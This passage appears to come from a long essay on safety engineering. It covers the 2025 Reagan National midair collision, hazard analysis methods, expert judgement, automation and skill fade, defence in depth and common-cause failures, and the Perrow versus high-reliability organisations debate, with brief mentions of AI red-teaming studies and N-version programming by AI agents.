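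NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the route's placement, the failure to review it and the failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. It also cites the system's excessive reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, and the tower's workload.

### Normalisation of deviance and hindsight bias

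The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle lost in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had unexpectedly damaged rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and approved further flights. Every safe return made the next approval easier. In Vaughan's account, the engineers' idea of what was normal gradually changed, and they did not knowingly gamble with lives.

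The NTSB saw the same process in Washington. Helicopter crews were supposed to identify an aircraft before asking for visual separation. One Army instructor admitted that he sometimes answered before he had seen traffic he knew was far away, and the NTSB thought the instructor on the helicopter had probably developed the same habit. The tower's operations manager described a "just make it work" routine that pushed controllers towards the limits of the rules. This had kept traffic moving for years without a collision, so it looked safe.

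Hindsight bias may instead explain why the warnings now look so clear. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical event had ended judged that outcome more likely than other people did, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. Someone who knows about the collision can easily pick out the 85 relevant pilot reports, but in 2024 they were about one in 190 of the reports concerning the airport. Among the controllers' mandatory reports, the share was about one in 1,900.

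The FAA's comparisons with other airports did not look alarming either. Reagan National had 13.9 automatic collision-avoidance instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. But collision-avoidance systems don't issue these instructions at low altitude, where the helicopter routes brought aircraft closest together. The FAA's analyses also combined all traffic, so they could not show a problem specific to helicopters.

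Hindsight probably exaggerates the significance of the 15,214 encounters. They made up 1.6 per cent of airline operations, and the radar data do not show how many pilots were keeping a safe distance by sight. Without comparable figures for other airports, an analyst could not have known whether the number was unusual. But hindsight is not needed to see why the working group's proposals mattered, because the controllers identified the dangerous place years before the collision. Anyone could also have found the 75-foot gap by comparing the helicopter chart with the approach path. In remarks that the NTSB published, Homendy called the accident "100% preventable". That is a fair judgement of the decision to keep the route, but an analyst with only the reports might not have predicted the collision.

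Both explanations can be partly right. Normalisation may explain why people at the time found close encounters unremarkable, and hindsight may lead investigators to overestimate how obvious the danger was. Defining a dangerous encounter in advance and counting such encounters the same way everywhere can help guard against both. The NTSB has asked the FAA to create such a definition and a public database of the encounters.

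### From a report to a repair

Analysts can find patterns by grouping reports by place, aircraft type and cause, and comparing them with automatically recorded data. A radar map would have shown where encounters clustered near Reagan National, and the reports would have suggested why. Analysts also need to notify the people involved in the incidents. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off warnings in airliners. The NTSB now wants the FAA to notify those involved in such events while the relevant data still exist.

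Each proposed repair needs a deadline and an owner with the authority to carry it out. The tower's working group could suggest moving Route 4 but could not move it, and nobody above the group had to respond by a set date. A named official responsible for the decision would have had to move the route or explain in writing why the risk was acceptable. A reply also encourages further reports, since people are less likely to report again if nothing seems to happen.

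The NTSB addressed each of its 50 recommendations from the Washington investigation to a particular organisation. US law gives the Department of Transportation 90 days to respond to recommendations it receives, but sets no general deadline for carrying them out. The NTSB publishes the status of each recommendation, so anyone can see whether the recipient has acted.

Sometimes the response is quick. On 11 March 2025, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were using the runway involved. Three days later, the FAA removed that section from its charts, which the NTSB recorded as exceeding its recommendation.

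Public tracking cannot force an agency to act, however. In 2016, the NTSB asked the FAA to use two fatal midair collisions as examples in training controllers. The FAA replied that it already taught "threat and error management", a method of spotting and reducing risks, and in 2022 it said it did not intend to include the two accidents. The NTSB closed the recommendation in 2023 with the status "Unacceptable Action". After the Washington collision, investigators asked the tower's controllers about threat and error management, and none recognised the term.

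## What domain experts contribute and where they fail

Controllers at Reagan National identified the dangerous section of Route 4 more than a decade before the collision, because they saw aircraft cross there every day. Such experience can help experts look for hazards while engineers are still designing a system, handle unexpected events while it is in use, and judge the evidence about it as investigators or regulators. These are separate skills, so a pilot who can land a badly damaged aircraft may not know how often such damage occurs.

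### Finding hazards in a design

If a company simply asks experts what could go wrong, they are likely to name problems they have met before. Hazard analysis methods give them a more systematic set of questions. In one such method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each part of a design could fail, what might cause the failure and how it would affect the whole system.

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) analysed a car's automatic braking system. The system uses a radar and a camera to detect obstacles, warns the driver of a possible collision, and brakes if the driver does not respond. For the FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), they scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then ranked the failures by the product of the three scores. A failure to switch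 from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker impersonating a sensor scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, the lowest of the 21 entries, despite having the highest possible severity. Sulaman and colleagues warn that such rankings can mislead.

Because FMEA starts from failures, analysts can overlook accidents in which nothing fails. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts from how the system is controlled. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system. Next, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they look for scenarios in which that could happen.

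Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the car's brake command.

| What is wrong with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The car ahead stops suddenly and the brakes stay off |
| The controller gives it | The brakes come on when the road is clear and a lorry is close behind |
| Its timing or order | The brakes come on too late to avoid a collision |
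| Its duration | The brakes release before the car has slowed enough |

In the last step, the analysts might ask why the brakes would release early. In the system that Sulaman and colleagues studied, the driver's braking resets the controller. Suppose a driver, startled by the warning, touches the pedal lightly, and the controller treats this as the driver taking over. It cancels the automatic braking, and the car hits the obstacle. Every part has worked as specified, so an FMEA has no obvious row for this accident.

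STPA still depends on what the analysts know. It would have prompted the rental company's engineers to ask when disabling a moving car could cause trouble, but someone would have had to think of cars on ferries.

### What the methods find

Published comparisons do not fully support Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA found everything the older methods found in every comparison, along with many other scenarios, and took much less time. For the braking system, the FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA 22, but the STPA missed eight of the FMEA's. Neither included a hazard caused by human error, possibly because the system needs little human input. Such omissions can have serious consequences, as Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots of the 737 MAX showed.

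The two analyses shared 13 hazards. Applying the overlap method used to estimate unreported drug mix-ups would give a total of about 36 hazards, so both analyses missed perhaps six. This estimate is rough because some entries in one analysis matched two in the other. The analyst who did the FMEA had 20 years of industrial experience, while the one who did the STPA had at most five years in the field, so differences in the results may reflect the analysts as well as the methods.

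Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, gave 21 students the same training in FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis. In a fault tree, analysts work back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of students applied the methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. On average, they found 44 per cent of the pooled safety requirements with STPA, 33 per cent with FMEA and 23 per cent with fault trees. STPA took longest, at 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

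The pool contained only requirements that at least one group had found, so each method's true share of the requirements was probably lower. The students also had little experience, and the study counted requirements without weighing their importance. The result still favours STPA for systems that contain a lot of software, as does *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, which compares it with functional hazard analysis. But no method found even half of the pool, so a team that has the resources for a second method has good reason to use one.

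### Specialists who test AI models

A trained AI model has no complete specification to analyse, so specialists often test it with tasks from their own field. Crystal Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to look for bad answers to realistic medical questions. Medically trained reviewers then checked the results. Of 1,504 responses from OpenAI's models, 20 per cent were inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate or biased, or breached privacy.

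A person without medical training would have missed many of these, since a wrong dose can sound as plausible as the right one. The participants were trying to provoke errors, so the 20 per cent is not an error rate for ordinary use. The models are also long out of date. A more lasting result is that newer models gave inappropriate answers in 21.5 per cent of the cases the oldest model had handled well.

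Specialists can also reveal abilities that a developer might not notice. Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025) worked with experienced virologists to build the *Virology Capabilities Test*, a set of 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory work. Virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 44 per cent.

Writing this test required virologists, but the scores also suggest a limit on what specialists can do. When a model outperforms most of them, they cannot judge an unfamiliar answer from their own knowledge and have to check it another way, such as with an experiment.

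### How experts recognise a situation

Experts may have no time for analysis while a system is operating. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions under pressure. Most commanders considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. As Kahneman and Klein recount in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a commander would recognise a familiar pattern in the fire and think of a plan, then imagine carrying it out. If the plan seemed likely to fail, the commander changed it or moved on to the next most plausible one. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

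Experts often cannot explain how they recognise a problem. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the nurses' signs to train new nurses. Designers can use similar interviews to find hazards that operators know about but have never written down.

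The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, was much more sceptical of expert intuition than Klein, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse, and a commander soon finds out whether a judgement was right. Long-term world politics has no such cues, and in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts forecast it no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

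Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues but did not wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them himself.

The two conditions may hold for only part of a job. Auditors may be good at judging a company's unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. People often don't notice when they have moved outside the part they are good at, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a correct one.

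### Qantas 32 and Air France 447

On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), debris damaged the structure and many systems. Flight Safety Foundation adds that the debris opened a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. The crew took about 50 minutes to work through the first procedures the aircraft's computers displayed. They also tested how the aircraft handled and calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare, then landed safely at Singapore with all 440 passengers.

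Few pilots could have recognised this combination of failures from experience. But the crew recognised that the situation was abnormal, which Kahneman and Klein consider a mark of real expertise, and worked through it deliberately. They had practised many of the individual tasks, such as flying with a failed engine. They also tested the controls before landing, which gave them feedback while they were still high enough to use it.

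Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost some of its automatic protection against stalling. One of the two co-pilots at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

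The final report of the French investigation agency BEA (2012) shows that neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions held. The co-pilots had not practised hand-flying at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The cues were also misleading. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed reading became valid and the warning returned.

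The two crews faced different conditions, so the comparison is not a fair test of them. The Qantas aircraft was still controllable, and the five pilots on board had time to divide the work and check one another. *Qantas Flight 32* (Sullivan, 2010) explains that one of them was training to assess other captains and another was supervising that training. The Air France aircraft was close to stalling within a minute, while its captain was resting outside the cockpit. Other crews had kept control after similar airspeed failures, so the problem was manageable, at least for some pilots. Still, the comparison suggests that designers should give crews time where they can, because even very good pilots need it when they do not recognise a situation.

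### The ironies of automation

The autopilot on Flight 447 handed over control at a difficult moment to pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the general problem a quarter of a century earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but also uses examples from aviation.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them. The designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble. They also automate only the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

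An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skills, but these deteriorate without use. Bainbridge notes that experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshoot and then overcorrect. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Something is also probably wrong when the operator has to take over, so the task requires more skill than usual.

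Automation also weakens operators' thinking skills. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn to use it well only by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the current state of the system. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before taking charge. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time for this.

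According to Bainbridge, even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a system for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers can ask operators to write down readings, but operators can record numbers without noticing what they mean. An automatic alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. And if engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen.

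Automation leaves people the hardest cases and removes much of the practice they need to handle them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training. The problem may go unnoticed with the first operators of an automated plant, because they learned their skills by running it manually, but their successors will never have done so.

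*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reports that faster and more reliable technology had not removed the original ironies. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve. This matters for AI because European law requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that such oversight can create an illusion of control if people have responsibility but no real means to prevent harm.

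### Evidence that skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who thought actively about the flight while the automation was on tended to retain these skills better.

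This partly supports Bainbridge, but it also suggests that well-learned manual skills may last longer than she feared. The study was small and did not follow the pilots over time, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost.

In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent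 confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, since the doctors may have become used to waiting for the AI to highlight growths. But this was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the statistical adjustments did not capture.

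In the study's later period, doctors working with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it in the earlier period. If the AI was helping, this suggests that either the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were performing worse for some reason. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI caused it to decline. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI regularly and others not to, then compare how both groups perform without it.

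### Practice as a remedy

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator, as reactor operators do. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She argues that the response has to be automatic if a failure develops within seconds. In her view, engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

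Practice works less well if trainees know what is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded correctly and consistently when the emergencies were presented in the usual way, but their responses were less suitable and varied widely when the emergencies were unexpected. They had learned what to do in each emergency but had less practice in recognising one. Airlines can make simulator sessions more useful by varying the timing and form of the emergencies.

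Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can use faults that are new to the trainee and teach general strategies, such as keeping the aircraft stable before looking for the cause. Bainbridge points out the irony of training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their judgement when the instructions do not fit.

### Judging the evidence

An investigator can check theories about an accident against recordings and wreckage, while a regulator has to judge beforehand, with much less evidence, whether a design is safe enough. Both may make some judgements better with a formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared expert judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies and the expert judgements in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas do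 well when the cues are weak, mainly because they apply the same rule every time. Deciding which of several thousand incident reports to read first may be such a task. But a formula needs many similar past cases, so it is of little use for a new kind of failure.

Experts can be overconfident, particularly when several pieces of weak evidence agree. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed badly. Each member spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then everyone reads theirs aloud, starting with the leader. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

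Asking more experts helps less if they share the same blind spots. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a fifth of all hazards. If they err independently, together they will miss only about one hazard in 3,000. But if their profession's training does not cover one hazard in ten, all five will miss that tenth, and so will any additional reviewers from the same profession.

Experts' judgements may also depend on who employs them. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, even though they all used standard scoring methods.

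An employer can also overrule experts who reach an unwelcome conclusion. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and the company's managers reversed it. Specialists paid by an AI developer to test its models could face similar pressure, especially if they need the developer's permission to publish what they find.

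Experts find it hardest to judge events that have never happened, because they get no feedback on those judgements. Suppose a regulator approves 20 designs, believing that each has a one in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic accident per year, when the true chance is one in 1,000. Over 30 years, there is still a 55 per cent chance that none of the designs will have such an accident, so the regulator may well retire believing that the estimates were sound. Colleagues can still check the assumptions behind the estimates.

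## Why several defences are combined, and whether that can be enough

Testing, monitoring, incident reporting and expert judgement each miss some kinds of unintended behaviour, so makers of dangerous systems use them together. They also build successive safeguards into the system itself, each meant to work if the earlier ones fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. For example, an insulin pump's program might block any dose above a set limit, while a separate circuit cuts power to the motor if the motor runs too long, and an alarm sounds if the patient's blood sugar falls. An error in the program then causes serious harm only if the other safeguards also fail.

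### Layers with holes

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how accidents get through such layers. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) distinguishes active failures, such as a pilot's error, from latent ones, which often come from decisions by designers or managers. An accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity" through all the layers. Reason later drew the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. Another slice usually blocks the path through a hole, but occasionally the holes line up and an accident can happen.

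Reason cites an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysts found 387 root causes, of which front-line operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. Most of the others began in maintenance or management. Such figures depend partly on how far back the analysts look, since tracing causes back far enough usually leads to a manager. Reason also admits that his idea of latent failures would have little value if people could recognise them only after an accident.

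Layers can hide one another's faults. If the pump's program starts commanding overdoses and the circuit stops every one, the patient may notice nothing, although only the circuit and the alarm now protect them. Reason warned that defence in depth makes a system opaque to the people who run it. Operators therefore need to test each layer separately and investigate whenever a later layer stops something an earlier one should have caught.

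### When safeguards fail together

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both will fail on the same demand once in a million. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both, they will fail together about once in 10,000 demands, or 100 times as often. The table shows the results for other shares and for a third safeguard with the same weakness.

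| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards all fail once in | Three safeguards all fail once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 91,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 9,900 | 10,000 |

When the safeguards can fail from a common cause, the third adds almost no protection. Reducing the shared failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent helps far more.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault. Suppose two safeguards work perfectly except in extreme heat, which accompanies 1 per cent of demands, when each has an independent one in ten chance of failing. Each fails once in 1,000 demands overall, but both fail together once in 10,000, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were unrelated. A single event can also disable many safeguards at once, as when the 2011 tsunami knocked out most of the emergency generators at Fukushima.

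### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Shared faults also limit what majority voting among separately written programs can achieve, as Knight and Leveson found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

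Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear. Students at different universities still made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

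The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake about circles, even though they came from different agents and were written in different programming languages.

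Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three voting by majority. However, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the groups would have averaged less than one failure if the programs had failed independently. More than half of the single-program average also came from one very bad program, which the other two in a group could usually outvote. Voting was much less effective against the mistake that many programs shared.

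Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 problems and twelve AI models. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all five. Using different models therefore helps, but it does not make the failures independent.

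### One assumption behind four defences

Testing, monitoring, reporting and expertise look more varied than 27 copies of a program, but one mistaken assumption can weaken all of them. Suppose the makers of an insulin pump assume that a unit of insulin always has the same effect, although insulin loses strength in heat. They build this assumption into their simulation and run their trial in a cool hospital. Their alarms check how much insulin the pump delivers, which is correct even when the insulin has spoiled. Their form for reporting problems has questions about the battery and the motor, but not about whether the pump was left in the sun. Their trainers teach nurses to suspect the patient's diet when blood sugar is high. More tests and alarms of the same kind, or more nurses with the same training, would probably not reveal the problem.

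Before the Washington collision, the FAA's mandatory reports and its reviews of flagged encounters had a similar weakness, because both focused mainly on broken rules.

One way to look for such weaknesses is to list each defence's assumptions and see which ones they all share. Someone from outside the project should then check the shared assumptions, since the team is likely to find them too obvious to question.

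### Perrow's argument

Perrow doubted that safeguards could ever be enough for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where failures combine in unforeseen ways and operators have too little time to recover. He argued that adding safeguards does not solve the problem, because it makes the system more complex, and that some serious accidents are therefore inevitable. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, since the accidents they might cause would be unacceptable.

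It is plausible that any large system will have combinations of parts that nobody foresaw. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these are harmless, but no team can study them all. Some safeguards, such as lifeboats, work whatever caused the accident.

The premise about time is true of a rocket in flight, but designers can often loosen the coupling, though this usually makes the system slower or more expensive.

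The most original part of Perrow's argument is his claim that safeguards can create new risks. Adding one part to a system of 100 creates 100 new pairs of parts that could interact, and a safeguard can also encourage people to take risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints had a second rubber seal in case the first one failed. The second seal made managers more confident about launching in cold weather, but both seals failed. Testing a safeguard can also be dangerous. The Chernobyl accident began during a safety test that required operators to switch off the emergency cooling.

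But not all safety measures add complexity. Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considers only redundancy, meaning spare parts and extra checks. A factory that replaces a poisonous chemical with a harmless one no longer needs an alarm for leaks of the poison, so it becomes safer and simpler. Perrow's claim is a good reason to be careful about adding safeguards, but it does not show that every safety improvement is self-defeating.

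A claim that an accident is "inevitable" also needs a time period. If 100 plants each have a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per year, there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one in 30 years. If each plant's annual chance is one in a million, this falls to 0.3 per cent. An accident is inevitable in both cases if the plants run for long enough, but a society might reasonably accept the lower risk and reject the higher one.

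### The case for high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They chose the US air traffic control system, a Californian power company and the Navy's aircraft carriers.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how jets land on aircraft carriers. Each jet catches a cable with its hook, and crews must set four machines to suit the aircraft's weight. A wrong setting can tear off the hook or let the aircraft roll over the edge of the deck. Separate teams set the machines in different compartments, and up to a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987, the USS Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, which required about a million settings, without losing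 an aircraft to a reported setting error. Experienced crew estimated that the whole US fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in 20 years.

The carriers achieved this even though almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months. New sailors trained constantly and learned from long-serving petty officers. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights if they saw a danger, and was not punished for being wrong.

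When an air traffic controller had an unusually large number of aircraft to handle, colleagues would gather round, watch the screen and silently point out dangers. They left once the load eased.

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and colleagues later described five habits of such organisations. Staff look for small signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to the work as it happens, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

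This answers much of Perrow's argument well. Nobody on a carrier can predict every combination of events, but people who know the normal routine well can notice a departure from it and stop work in time. Extra people, unlike spare pumps, can also question one another.

However, the evidence has a serious weakness, because the researchers selected organisations with good safety records and then looked for what they had in common. Organisations with poor records might have had the same habits, so only a comparison could show whether those habits improved safety. In *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts also acknowledges that the units studied were parts of larger organisations and may not have been representative of them.

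Conditions on the carriers also made safety easier to achieve. Leveson and colleagues point out that a sailor can only stop a landing, and stopping one is almost always safe in the open sea. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly towards an aircraft taking off from another runway. In peacetime, a carrier can also wait for better weather. The organisations in the study used stable technology that they understood very well, whereas a company that changes its product every few weeks has much less time to learn how each version behaves.

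### Sagan's near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons. After studying the military's records, he concluded that Perrow's theory explained the history better, even though no weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability researchers.

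One of Sagan's cases supports Perrow's point about added safeguards. To help prevent false alarms, the Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, where the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968, a bomber on this mission crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, commanders might have mistaken it for the start of a Soviet attack.

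Other cases are harder to interpret. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

Leveson and colleagues note that readers can take such near misses as evidence of either luck or robust defences. Knowing what prevented each accident helps to decide between the two. If a safeguard worked as planned, that is evidence that the defences were sound. At Volk Field, a quick-thinking officer intervened successfully after the planned system had failed, which supports the high-reliability researchers' faith in people. But his success also depended partly on luck, because nothing in the base's design ensured that he would reach the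 runway in time.

### Reliability, safety and ordinary success

Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both confuse reliability with safety. The high-reliability researchers assume that nothing will go wrong if every person and part performs reliably. Like Perrow, they overlook accidents that happen without any such failure, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Reactors of the Chernobyl type had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures, but this did not prevent an accident when operators put one into a dangerous state.

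Given this objection, engineers can ask which dangerous states a particular design allows and how to prevent them, rather than whether an industry is inherently accident-prone. If the design is flawed, an organisation that carries it out with great discipline may only cause the same accident more consistently.

Since the early 2000s, Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and other researchers in resilience engineering have studied how work normally succeeds as well as how it fails. They argue that written procedures never cover everything, so people constantly adjust their work to interruptions, shortages and surprises. For example, a nurse who notices that two patients share a surname might move one to another room. No accident follows, so there is nothing to report, but the hospital could learn from the nurse's precaution.

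This gives researchers far more to study, because successes greatly outnumber accidents. However, a successful adjustment can still be dangerous, like the "just make it work" routine at Reagan National's tower. To tell useful adjustments from dangerous ones, observers need to know how much safety margin remained, which they cannot learn from a good outcome.

### What evidence could settle the dispute

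Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree about whether good organisation can make up for a complex, tightly coupled design. Perrow accepted that good management prevents some accidents, and the researchers did not claim that the organisations they studied could never have one. The disagreement matters most when even one accident would be intolerable, because Perrow would then give up the technology, while the researchers would try to manage it better.

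Decades of safe operation do not show whether combined defences are enough. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years without an accidental nuclear detonation. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates higher than about one in 27 years. The chance of 80 years without an accident would be 45 per cent if the true rate were one in a century and 99 per cent if it were one in 10,000 years, so the record favours the lower rate by a factor of only about two. Weapons, procedures and the number of bombers in the air have also changed, so the early decades are weaker evidence of the present risk.

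One accident would be strong evidence against the lower rate, but it would not settle the dispute, because neither theory predicts a particular rate. US air traffic control was one of the Berkeley group's model organisations, and in 2025 it was guiding the airliner that collided with a helicopter over the Potomac. After the event, a follower of Perrow could too easily call the collision a normal accident, and an opponent could too easily reply that the tower had lost the habits of a high-reliability organisation.

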